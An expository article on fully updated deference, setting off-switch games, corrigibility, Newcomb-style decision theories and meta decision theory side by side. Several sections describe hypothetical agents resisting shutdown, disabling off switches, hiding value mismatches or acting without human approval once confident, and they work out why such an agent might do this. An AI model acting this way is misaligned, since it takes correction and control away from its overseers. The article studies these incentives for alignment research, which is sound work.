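# Fully updated deference and uncertainty about decision theories

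## Values, decision theories and an agent unsure of either

Fully updated deference is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial agents that act as people intend. An agent unsure of its values has a reason to let better-informed people overrule it, but it also has a reason to learn from them, and it needs them less as it learns. Would the same happen to an agent that knew its values but was unsure which decision theory to follow?

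Deference here means that an agent lets another party's decision stand even when its own current estimate favours a different option. How much weight the agent gives its estimate depends on what it believes and what it could still find out, so we begin with the ordinary theory of choice under uncertainty.

### Expected utility and the value of learning

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act will lead to it. Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. The spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. If the chance of rain is 60%, and the utilities are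 5 for carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for walking dry without one, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief, or credences, and Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent that receives evidence drops to zero its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. The result depends on the agent's prior, the credences it started with, so two agents with the same evidence can reach different conclusions. A possibility that starts at zero stays there whatever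 the agent sees.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has infection A with probability 0.7 and infection B with probability 0.3. Each infection has its own drug. The right drug has a utility of 100 and the wrong one 20. Prescribing for A has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, compared with 44 for prescribing for B, so a doctor who must decide now prescribes for A.

A laboratory then offers a test that identifies the correct infection 90% of the time. If the result is A, the doctor's credence in A rises to about 0.95. If the result is B, credence in B rises from 0.3 to about 0.79, and the doctor switches drugs. A doctor who follows the test gives the right drug 90% of the time, for an expected utility of 92. The gain of 16 over deciding now is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. It is also the most utility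 the doctor should give up to get the test. Information that is never wrong would be worth 24 here. Health economists use the value of such perfect information to judge which further research to fund, as in *A cost-effectiveness analysis of a preventive exercise program*, a study of cancer patients.

The same test is worth nothing if the doctor is already 99% sure of infection A, because a result of B lowers that only to about 92% and the prescription stays the same. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility, and raises it only where the evidence could change what the agent does. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retraces the proof and its forerunners. An agent that decides before seeing the evidence must pick one act and accept its average result across everything the evidence might have shown. An agent that looks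 first can pick the best act for each result and average over those. The second average is never lower than the first, and it is higher unless a single act is best whatever the evidence shows.

That proof holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography may reasonably decline to learn who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel.

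### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They set at least four requirements. The agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

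By default, an agent with a fixed utility function does not reliably let its programmers correct it. Say the agent maximises a function U, and the programmers realise that they meant to give it a different function, U*. The agent forecasts that it will achieve 10 units of U if it is left unchanged, but only 2 if the programmers make the change and its later self works for U*. It compares the two futures by U, the only standard it has, so it would give up anything short of 8 units to prevent the change. Telling the agent that its programmers always intended U* doesn't help, because it can believe this and still score the change badly. It may even gain by hiding the mismatch until the programmers can no longer act on it.

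Soares and colleagues reject the simple fix of adding penalties for deception to the utility function. The agent would still gain from influencing its programmers, so it would have reason to search for ways of doing so that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather have an agent that has no incentive to resist correction. One candidate is an agent that is unsure what its utility function ought to be, and so has something to learn from people who try to correct it.

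The agent in this argument has a fixed rule of choice as well as a fixed goal. The rule is to maximise expected utility, but this is not fully specified, because it relies on the probability that an act will lead to an outcome, and philosophers disagree about how to define that probability.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick brought the disagreement into the open in 1969 with a puzzle he named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and such forecasts are right 99% of the time. If the forecast was one box, the predictor put the million in the opaque box; if it was both, the predictor left that box empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*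 gives the standard payoffs:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A decision theory is a rule for which action is best, given an agent's beliefs and values. Evidential decision theory (EDT) favours the action that would be the best news about the outcome. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities: how likely is the million, given that the agent takes one box? If utility is proportional to money, the sums are:

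- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT recommends one box, and it would do so with a far worse predictor. Any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

Causal decision theory (CDT) favours the action expected to cause the best outcome. The predictor either filled the box or left it empty before the agent chose, so the agent's choice can't change its contents. Let x be the agent's credence that the million is there. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000x, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000x + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of x, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

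People who favour taking one box point out that almost everyone who does so leaves with a million, while almost everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the causal reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to do well would advise taking both, whatever she saw. On this view, the one-boxers got rich because the predictor offered them a better pair of options, much as business-class passengers tend to be rich, but not because they bought the ticket. Causal theorists can also accept that an agent warned in advance should cultivate a disposition to take one box, while insisting that taking both is the rational act once the boxes are on the table. The debate has continued for more than fifty years without consensus.

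The choice of theory also affects how much an agent will pay for information. Schwarz adds the offer of a free look inside the opaque box, which the predictor has taken into account. An agent that looks will then take both boxes under either theory, because it knows what the opaque box contains and taking both gets it $1,000 more. The predictor will have foreseen this, so looking is strong evidence that the box is empty. Under EDT, the expected value of looking is $11,000 and that of choosing without looking is $990,000. An agent following EDT would therefore turn down the free look, and would pay up to $979,000 to avoid being forced to look.

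CDT permits looking in that case, but Schwarz describes others in which an agent following CDT expects to do better by staying ignorant. In one, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would take unprompted, and a bystander offers a note that names the box with the money and is 90% reliable. The agent expects $1 if it doesn't read the note, but only 90 cents if it does, because it would then follow the note. These cases are contrived, but they show that Good's result depends on learning not changing the rest of the problem, a condition that can fail when a predictor is involved.

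Unlike CDT and EDT, updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Wei Dai outlined the idea in an August 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His first example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After heads, paying only loses $100, so agents following CDT or EDT refuse, while an agent following UDT pays. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since that is the policy it would have wanted the predictor to find. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes in UDT: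 the agent selects a rule for deciding instead of a single decision, and it stops conditioning on what it has observed. The drawback, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, is that the agent must be able to foresee, from its earlier standpoint, every situation that could arise.

### Facts, values and how to choose

An agent can be unsure of the facts, of its values, or of how to choose given both. The doctor's doubt between infections A and B is about facts. Suppose a laboratory test settles that question and leaves a choice between two drugs. One adds two years of life with constant nausea, and the other adds one year without it. The doctor may know all this and still be uncertain about values, that is, about which result is better for the patient. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can know exactly how accurate the predictor is, be certain that more money is better, and still not know whether to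 take one box or two. More data on the predictor's record would not help, because CDT and EDT recommend different choices given the same data.

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues think it is reasonable to have some doubt about which theory is correct. CDT has more adherents, but informed experts endorse EDT, and given that disagreement nobody should be close to certain. The paper also describes a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake, in which $5 buys a book from the distant future that settles which theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless not to buy it. If they are right, information about decision theories can be worth paying for, as the doctor's test was.

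Any agent acting in the world is uncertain about some facts. But an artificial agent that maximises one fixed utility function by one fixed rule has no uncertainty about the function or the rule unless its designers add it. The case for this built-in uncertainty is better developed for values than for decision theories.

One reason to make an agent uncertain about its values is that nobody can write down the right utility function. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a system that kidnaps people as test subjects in order to cure cancer. Its designers meant it to find a cure "without doing anything bad", but that phrase depends on a great deal of shared human context. The paper therefore proposes that agents learn what to value from data and question their operators where the data are ambiguous. The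 second reason is corrigibility. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) explains that a system that is learning its values has an incentive to obey a shutdown instruction as long as the instruction carries information about which actions are valuable. The off-switch game, a small model of a robot and a person who can turn it off, formalizes this incentive.

Soares and colleagues were sceptical early on that uncertainty would make an agent accept correction. In their example, an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, but unsure how, would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. It is uncertain only about the question its designers left open, and their mistake was in how they framed that question.

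The case for uncertainty about decision theories starts from the lack of a settled answer and the harm a wrong guess could do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes how a blackmailer could exploit either standard theory. In the example for EDT, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict what the agent will do. The researcher asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the request arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an agent following EDT pays, even though paying has no effect on whether the scandal is real. The researcher can therefore collect whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

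An agent following CDT avoids that trap but is vulnerable to another. The researcher releases a dormant computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. Once the virus is in place, paying costs less than refusing, so the agent pays, and the researcher can count on this. Because the researcher releases the virus only when sure of payment, an agent certain to refuse would never face the threat.

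A designer who permanently builds in either theory also builds in its weakness, which is a reason to leave the choice open so that later argument, or other people, can correct it. This extends the reasoning about values to decision theories, a step Soares and Fallenstein do not take. They want the right theory worked out in advance, and warn that causal reasoning may be good enough to build a smarter-than-human system but still lead that system to act badly. An agent left uncertain would still need a way to act, such as a meta decision theory that weights each theory's verdict by the agent's credence in it. If the agent could rewrite its own code, it might also remove the uncertainty.

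## How learning ends deference based on uncertain values

The off-switch game is the standard model of deference under uncertain values. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when a robot would have a reason of its own to let a person switch it off. The robot aims only to maximise the person's utility. It doesn't know exactly what that utility is, so it treats the person's actions, including pressing the switch, as evidence about it.

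### The off-switch game

The robot has one action in mind, and it moves first. It has three options:

- Act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
- Propose the action and wait. The person either lets it go ahead, for a result worth U, or presses the switch, for a result worth 0.
- Switch itself off, for a result worth 0.

The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Suppose the person is rational, meaning she allows the action whenever U is at least zero and presses the switch whenever U is negative. A robot that waits then gets the gain if the action is good and avoids the loss if it is bad.

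To put a number on this, let E[U; U > 0] stand for the expected gains: each positive value of U, multiplied by its probability and added up. Let E[−U; U < 0] stand for the expected losses, written as a positive number. Acting at once is worth the gains minus the losses, waiting is worth the gains alone, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting therefore beats acting by the size of the losses, and beats switching off by the size of the gains. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the advantage of waiting over the better alternative, which makes it the smaller of these two amounts:

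Δ = min{E[U; U > 0], E[−U; U < 0]}

Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never does worse by waiting for a rational person. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, both amounts are above zero and waiting is strictly best. This is the paper's Theorem 1, and it holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The person's choice shows whether U is positive, and the robot can use that information before the action is taken.

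If an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, then at p = 0.6 the expected value of acting at once is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a rational person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action in the bad cases. The difference of 4 is the incentive to defer, and it is also the value of perfect information about the action. That value was 24 for the doctor choosing between two drugs.

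The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In this example it equals 10(1 − p) when p is above one half, so it falls to 1 at p = 0.9 and to 0.1 at p = 0.99. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution. The incentive goes to zero as the variance does, whatever the mean. It also shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction, because the person is then less likely to change what the robot would have done.

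At the limit, where the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational (Corollary 1). Even then the robot is indifferent, because it already knows what she will choose and gains nothing by waiting. If she might choose wrongly, waiting can only hurt. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the task is clear and the toddler shouldn't have access to an off switch.

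Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a person who makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability. The expected value of waiting is then the expected gains she correctly allows minus the expected losses she wrongly allows. In the example, if she errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 0.5, while acting at once is worth 20p − 10. The two are equal at p = 0.95.

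| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Once p passes 0.95, the robot stops deferring. It defers only while it thinks the person is more likely than it is to be right about the action, so with these payoffs this threshold is always one minus her error rate. Similarly, below p = 0.05, the robot switches itself off without asking.

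Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). She is almost perfectly rational when β is close to zero, and allows the action with probability close to 1/2 when β is very large. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that if the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the robot defers exactly when |μ| is no greater than σ²/(2β). If β is 2 and σ is 4, the limit is 4, so a robot that expects the action to be worth 3 will wait for approval. If learning halves σ to 2 and leaves the estimate at 3, the limit falls to 1 and the robot goes ahead without asking, because it now has less to learn from the person, even though she is as reliable as before.

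Designers could try to keep σ high by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate this with a robot that serves customers whose tastes it must estimate from noisy reports. Extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches that of a correct Bayesian update, and the value lost to reach a given level of deference grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

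### A robot with other ways to learn

The robot in the game can learn about U only by letting the person decide. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. They write that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

The earlier example shows how this could happen. At p = 0.6, waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time has an expected utility of 5.5. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and study the person's past choices until it could tell with 99% accuracy whether the action was good. If it then acted only when it found the action good, its expected utility would be 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 4 = 5.9. The robot would prefer this to deferring as long as doing the study reduced its expected utility by less than 0.4. The study could plausibly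 be more reliable than the person's own verdict, because it can draw on thousands of her decisions, and her verdict is only one, perhaps made in a hurry.

If the person never erred, the robot would have no such motive, because waiting for her would be worth 6, the same as the best possible study. But the robot's only reason to wait would still be the information in her choice, and any equally informative source would give it the same benefit.

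### Learn first, then optimise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a general objection on this possibility. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, states the objection in full. The article starts from the most favourable case for deference and then adds one more option.

The agent in this argument has a meta-utility function, which is a probability distribution over candidate utility functions, tied to evidence about which one is correct. It starts by giving each of three candidates, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a probability of one third. The candidates differ enough that no single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The agent also believes that people's behaviour depends on which candidate is correct. If U₂ is correct, it expects people left to themselves to pursue some goal V₂, which need not match U₂ exactly,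 and the best result they can manage to score fairly well on U₂. The same goes for the other two.

Now suppose the agent comes to favour U₁ and starts optimising for it. It then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. On its own beliefs, they would be unlikely to do this if U₁ were correct, so it rules out U₁ and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. It has five options:

1. Carry on optimising U₁.
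2. Switch to U₂.
3. Switch to U₃.
4. Optimise the average of U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down and let people pursue whatever they actually value.

Arbital gives no figures, so these are invented for illustration. Let 100 be the best score the agent could achieve on whichever function is correct. Continuing to pursue U₁ scores 0, because the agent has ruled it out. Pursuing only U₂ scores 100 if U₂ is correct and 0 if U₃ is, for an average of 50, and pursuing only U₃ has the same average. A compromise between the two scores 55 either way. If the agent shuts down, people score 70, because they are less capable than the agent and their goals only resemble its candidates. Shutting down is therefore the agent's best option.

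People do better here despite being worse optimisers, because they pursue the right function while the agent would be guessing or hedging. Their advantage grows with the number of candidate functions. If ten very different functions were equally likely, optimising fully for one of them would score only 10 on average. Their advantage disappears when hedging loses little value. In Yudkowsky's example, U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples. An agent unsure between them would probably do better by filling half the universe with each than by leaving it to people, who would make few of either.

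The additional option is to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible about which function is correct, and then optimise that function. Suppose the agent expects to identify the correct function 95% of the time, for an average score of 95, and subtracts 5 for the delay and the trouble of resisting shutdown. This option then scores 90, compared with 70 for shutting down. The agent would break even if it expected to be right 75% of the time.

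The agent was willing to shut down and leave decisions to people because it thought their behaviour depended on the correct function. If it is right, it can instead learn the function by watching them. In the off-switch game, the robot learned by waiting for the person to decide, and it could still act if she approved, whereas shutdown in Yudkowsky's case leaves the agent unable to learn or do anything further. Once the agent has taken in all the evidence it can usefully get, it is fully updated and gains nothing more by deferring.

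Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument as a short comic dialogue. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its makers argue that, since it can't be sure of the colour, it should let them switch it off. They would then fill the universe with things they value, and at least the colour would be right. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips. It was uncertain only about the colour, and one question removed that uncertainty. The dialogue doesn't show whether a more carefully designed agent would also end up confident of the wrong thing.

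### Resisting shutdown before learning

So far this shows only that the agent will eventually stop deferring. When the programmers reach for the button, it still has equal credence in U₂ and U₃. If it deferred until it had finished learning, they would have time to stop it.

Yudkowsky replies that the agent can foresee its later confidence. It can't predict which function the evidence will favour, because any such prediction would already be part of its current beliefs. But it can predict that it will prefer continuing to shutting down in either case. If it learns that U₂ is correct, it can score 100 on U₂ by continuing, compared with 70 if it hands over to people, and the same holds for U₃. Averaging over the possible findings, and allowing for mistakes and losses, it now values staying on at 90. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still unsure.

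A doctor waiting for a laboratory result has the same kind of reason to object if someone tries to take her off the case the night before it arrives.

The agent must be able to make this forecast. According to Arbital, good human-level reasoning about its own future would be enough, and weaker reasoning might be. If its programmers can foresee that it will eventually want to run things without them, an agent that forecasts at least as well as they do can foresee it too. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent whose uncertain utility function will update to some final function T will be as corrigible or incorrigible as an agent that had T from the start.

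This conclusion seems too strong when learning takes a lot of resources. If investigating and resisting together reduce the payoff by 30 points instead of 5, staying on is worth 65 and the agent accepts shutdown. An agent that had U₂ from the start would have nothing to investigate, so it would lose points only for resisting and might well refuse shutdown. Uncertainty therefore gives people some protection while learning is slow, resource-intensive or unreliable. This protection weakens as the agent gets better at learning, which is when people are likely to need it most.

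Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, find the same effect in a many-round version of the off-switch game. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the family of games in which a robot learns a person's utility function while trying to maximise it. Their example has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut off. In a one-round game, the robot would comply. With 99 rounds left, it learns from her instruction that the first action is bad, but instead of shutting off it skips its turn and proposes the other action in the next round, since that could earn it as much as 99.

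Freedman and Gleave also suggest fixing this by letting the person reply "wait" as well as "shut off". A rational person who wants the robot to try something else will then tell it to wait. If she tells it to shut off instead, the robot can infer that no other action is worth taking, so it has no reason to stay on. This fix works only if the robot trusts her never to give the wrong reply. Freedman and Gleave think that trust becomes less reasonable as the robot's plans get longer, because long plans are harder for people to evaluate.

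Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, answered Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published with its retelling. Russell suggested treating "do nothing and keep observing" as the robot's proposed action. By the theorem, the robot will let the person veto this proposal unless it is already certain what she will decide, and Russell saw no reason for anyone to object to observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring when it expects no further evidence to settle its remaining doubts, and that it may still be far from certain at that point. He argued that the agent can foresee that moment and will protect itself beforehand.

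Russell is right that Theorem 1 applies to observing, as long as U counts everything the robot will later do with what it observes and the person chooses by that same U. But a person who chose that way would not press the button in Yudkowsky's case, because by the correct function letting the agent carry on is worth 90 and stopping it is worth 70. The programmers are reaching for the button anyway, so from the agent's point of view they are making a mistake. The agent is in much the same position as the car with the toddler. Yudkowsky assumed only that human goals score fairly well on the correct function, so people could still stop an agent when carrying on would score higher on the agent's own target.

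### What the argument assumes

The argument doesn't refute Theorem 1. It keeps several of the game's assumptions and changes others:

| Premise of Yudkowsky's argument | In the off-switch game |
|---|---|
| The agent pursues a target it is unsure of. | Granted. The robot maximises a utility function it doesn't know. |
| People's behaviour is evidence about the target. | Granted. A rational person's choice shows whether U is positive. |
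| The agent is able to avoid shutdown. | Granted. The robot can disable the switch at no cost. |
| The agent can get the evidence without leaving the decision to people. | Not granted. The person's choice at the switch is the only evidence. |
| With the evidence, the agent will do better by its target than people would. | Granted for good actions. Shutdown is worth 0, whatever people do afterwards. |
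| The agent plans for what it will know later. | Absent. The game lasts one round. |
| People may stop the agent when its target favours carrying on. | Ruled out by Theorem 1, but possible once people make mistakes. |

The most important premise is that the agent has access to other evidence, which is easy to believe outside the game. People reveal what they want in conversation, in writing and in what they buy, and an agent can study all of this without putting itself under anyone's control. It is less clear how far such evidence would narrow down a utility function. If the agent remained very uncertain, the scores in the example would move back towards those for guessing and hedging, and shutdown could again score highest.

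The agent must also value learning. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that AI agents might not, and that those that do might not be certain of learning our actual preferences. Either possibility weakens the case for deference in the off-switch game, in which the robot values the person's choice as reliable information. An agent that didn't value learning would also lack Yudkowsky's reason for staying on to investigate, though it might resist shutdown for other reasons.

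*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes more precisely what happens when an agent knows everything its overseers know. In its model, a person and an AI each see only part of the situation. If the AI's observations add nothing to what the person has seen, the AI can always defer without losing anything. If the person's observations add nothing to what the AI has seen, there is an optimal plan in which the AI never defers. This is true even if both are still uncertain about parts of the situation, because the AI only has to know whatever the person could have told it. An AI in this position doesn't strictly prefer to act alone, but it would if asking the person had even a slight disadvantage.

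Between those extremes, the AI may defer on some occasions and not on others. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, a person asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
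|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The AI then bypasses a perfectly rational person in half of all cases, and both are better off, because a mistake with legacy code does little harm and the person can't see which kind of code she is approving. Giving the person more information, or the AI less, doesn't always restore deference. Garber and colleagues show that either change can make the AI defer less often.

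### Extensions from 2025

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) drop some of the original game's simplifications and still find that deference depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. In their version, the person first sends the robot a set of her choices, from which it estimates her utility function. Deferring is always optimal if she is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal if she is prone to error and the robot has no uncertainty. If she is prone to error and the robot is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on how large her errors are compared with its uncertainty. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred.

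The fourth combination, a rational person and a robot with no uncertainty, is a tie, as in Corollary 1. Benavoli and colleagues show that the tie breaks if communication reduces utility at all. A robot with no uncertainty then always disables the switch, even when the person is perfectly rational.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second agent. In one of its models, an agent defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a person which of two moves to make. If the person is fully rational, the defender asks whenever it is at all uncertain about the relevant payoffs. If she chooses at random, the defender never does better by asking than by acting alone. Between these cases, the more error-prone she is, the more uncertain the defender must be before it asks.

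That pattern can break down when two agents share a supervisor and are unsure whether their interests conflict. Dable-Heath and colleagues find that, for some beliefs, an agent becomes less willing to act under supervision as the supervisor becomes more rational. Agrawal and colleagues describe a related problem where each agent would defer alone but not when they are together. In their example, two countries' cyber-defence systems each score 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. A system that waits while the other acts scores 2, so each will act if it expects the other to.

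None of these models includes an agent that keeps learning about the person while in use. Dable-Heath and colleagues discuss that case in an appendix, as a suggestion for further work. They expect that two agents that kept updating on a supervisor's feedback would converge on her true preferences and, unless she was perfectly rational, eventually stop being corrigible. They suggest limiting how far the agents' beliefs can move from where they started, but this would also limit how well the agents could learn their jobs.

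## Choosing while uncertain between decision theories

The robot in the off-switch game doesn't know which utility function to maximise, but it does know that it should choose by maximising expected utility. An agent unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT can't just apply that rule, because the two theories can assign different expected utilities to the same act. It also needs a rule for choosing an act based on its credences in the two theories.

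The simplest rule is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be correct, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. An agent with 51% credence in CDT would then behave exactly like one that was certain of CDT. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) defends a rule that also gives weight to the less likely theory.

### Meta decision theory

MacAskill's rule, meta decision theory, handles doubt about decision theories in the way the doctor handled doubt about infections. The agent works out what an option is worth under each theory, multiplies each figure by its credence in that theory, and adds the results. For an agent torn between EDT and CDT, the meta expected value of an option A is:

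MEV(A) = P(EDT) × V_EDT(A) + P(CDT) × V_CDT(A)

The agent takes the option with the highest total.

MacAskill and colleagues apply this to a version of Newcomb's problem that they call Moral Newcomb. An open box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A closed box holds ten doses if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both boxes. Each dose saves one life, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Let x be the agent's credence, before it chooses, that the closed box is full.

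| | Lives saved under EDT | Lives saved under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 10x |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 | 10x + 1 |

EDT favours taking one box by 8.8 lives, while CDT favours taking both by one life, whatever x is. If p is the agent's credence in EDT, taking one box has the higher meta expected value when 8.8p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/9.8 (about 10.2%). An agent with 85% credence in CDT and 15% in EDT therefore takes one box, even though CDT recommends taking both.

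The threshold depends on what the boxes contain. With five doses in the open box, EDT would favour taking one box by only 4.8 lives and CDT would favour taking both by 5, so the agent would need 51% credence in EDT to take only one box. In the standard Newcomb problem, if utility is proportional to money, about 0.1% credence in EDT is enough.

### Nozick's weights

Nozick proposed a rule with the same arithmetic in 1993, but he gave the weights a different meaning. On his view, the causal and evidential principles are both legitimate, and each weight measures how much force its principle has. The weights would remain even if nobody had any doubts about rationality.

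MacAskill objects that Nozick doesn't explain why one theory should count nine times as much as another, or why an agent should add the weighted values. If the weights were credences, the first would reflect how confident the agent is in each theory, and the second would follow from how an expectation is calculated.

The two readings imply different behavior for an agent that learns. Suppose one agent has 20% credence in EDT and another gives EDT a fixed weight of 20%. They make the same choices today. A convincing argument for CDT would change the first agent's weights but not the second's, because the second isn't uncertain between the theories. It already follows a single theory that mixes them. It could be uncertain about the right mixture, but that would be a further uncertainty that Nozick's proposal doesn't include.

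### Why hedge?

An agent may have reason to take notice of a decision theory that it thinks is probably wrong. MacAskill and colleagues begin with cases in which an agent that does so loses nothing by the standard of the theory it favours. In "Almost Equal Amounts", the open box holds $980,000 and the closed box holds $1 million or nothing. With a 99% reliable predictor, EDT values both options at $990,000, while CDT values taking both boxes at $980,000 more than taking only the closed one. An agent that is 90% confident in EDT can therefore take both boxes without losing anything by EDT's standard, and avoid a $980,000 loss by CDT's.

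"Empty Box" reverses this. The open box is empty, so both choices have equal value under CDT, while under EDT taking only the closed box is worth $980,000 more. Here even an agent that is 90% confident in CDT should take only the closed box. If CDT were correct, an agent that simply followed the correct theory would have no reason to do this.

These cases show only that a less likely theory can break ties. My Favourite Theory could handle them too if it used the second most likely theory whenever the favourite ranked the options equally. MacAskill uses two other cases, High-Stakes Predictor I and II, to support hedging proper, in which the less likely theory sometimes overrules the more likely one. The predictor in both is almost infallible.

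| | Closed box, if full | Open box | At stake under EDT | At stake under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Stakes Predictor I | A million doses | A stick of gum | About a million lives | A stick of gum |
| High-Stakes Predictor II | A million doses and a stick of gum | A million doses | A stick of gum | A million lives |

EDT recommends taking one box in each case, and CDT recommends taking two. MacAskill thinks taking both boxes is clearly a mistake in the first case, where the extra prize is gum, and taking only one is clearly a mistake in the second. Neither theory matches both of his judgments, but meta decision theory does for any agent with reasonable credence in each theory.

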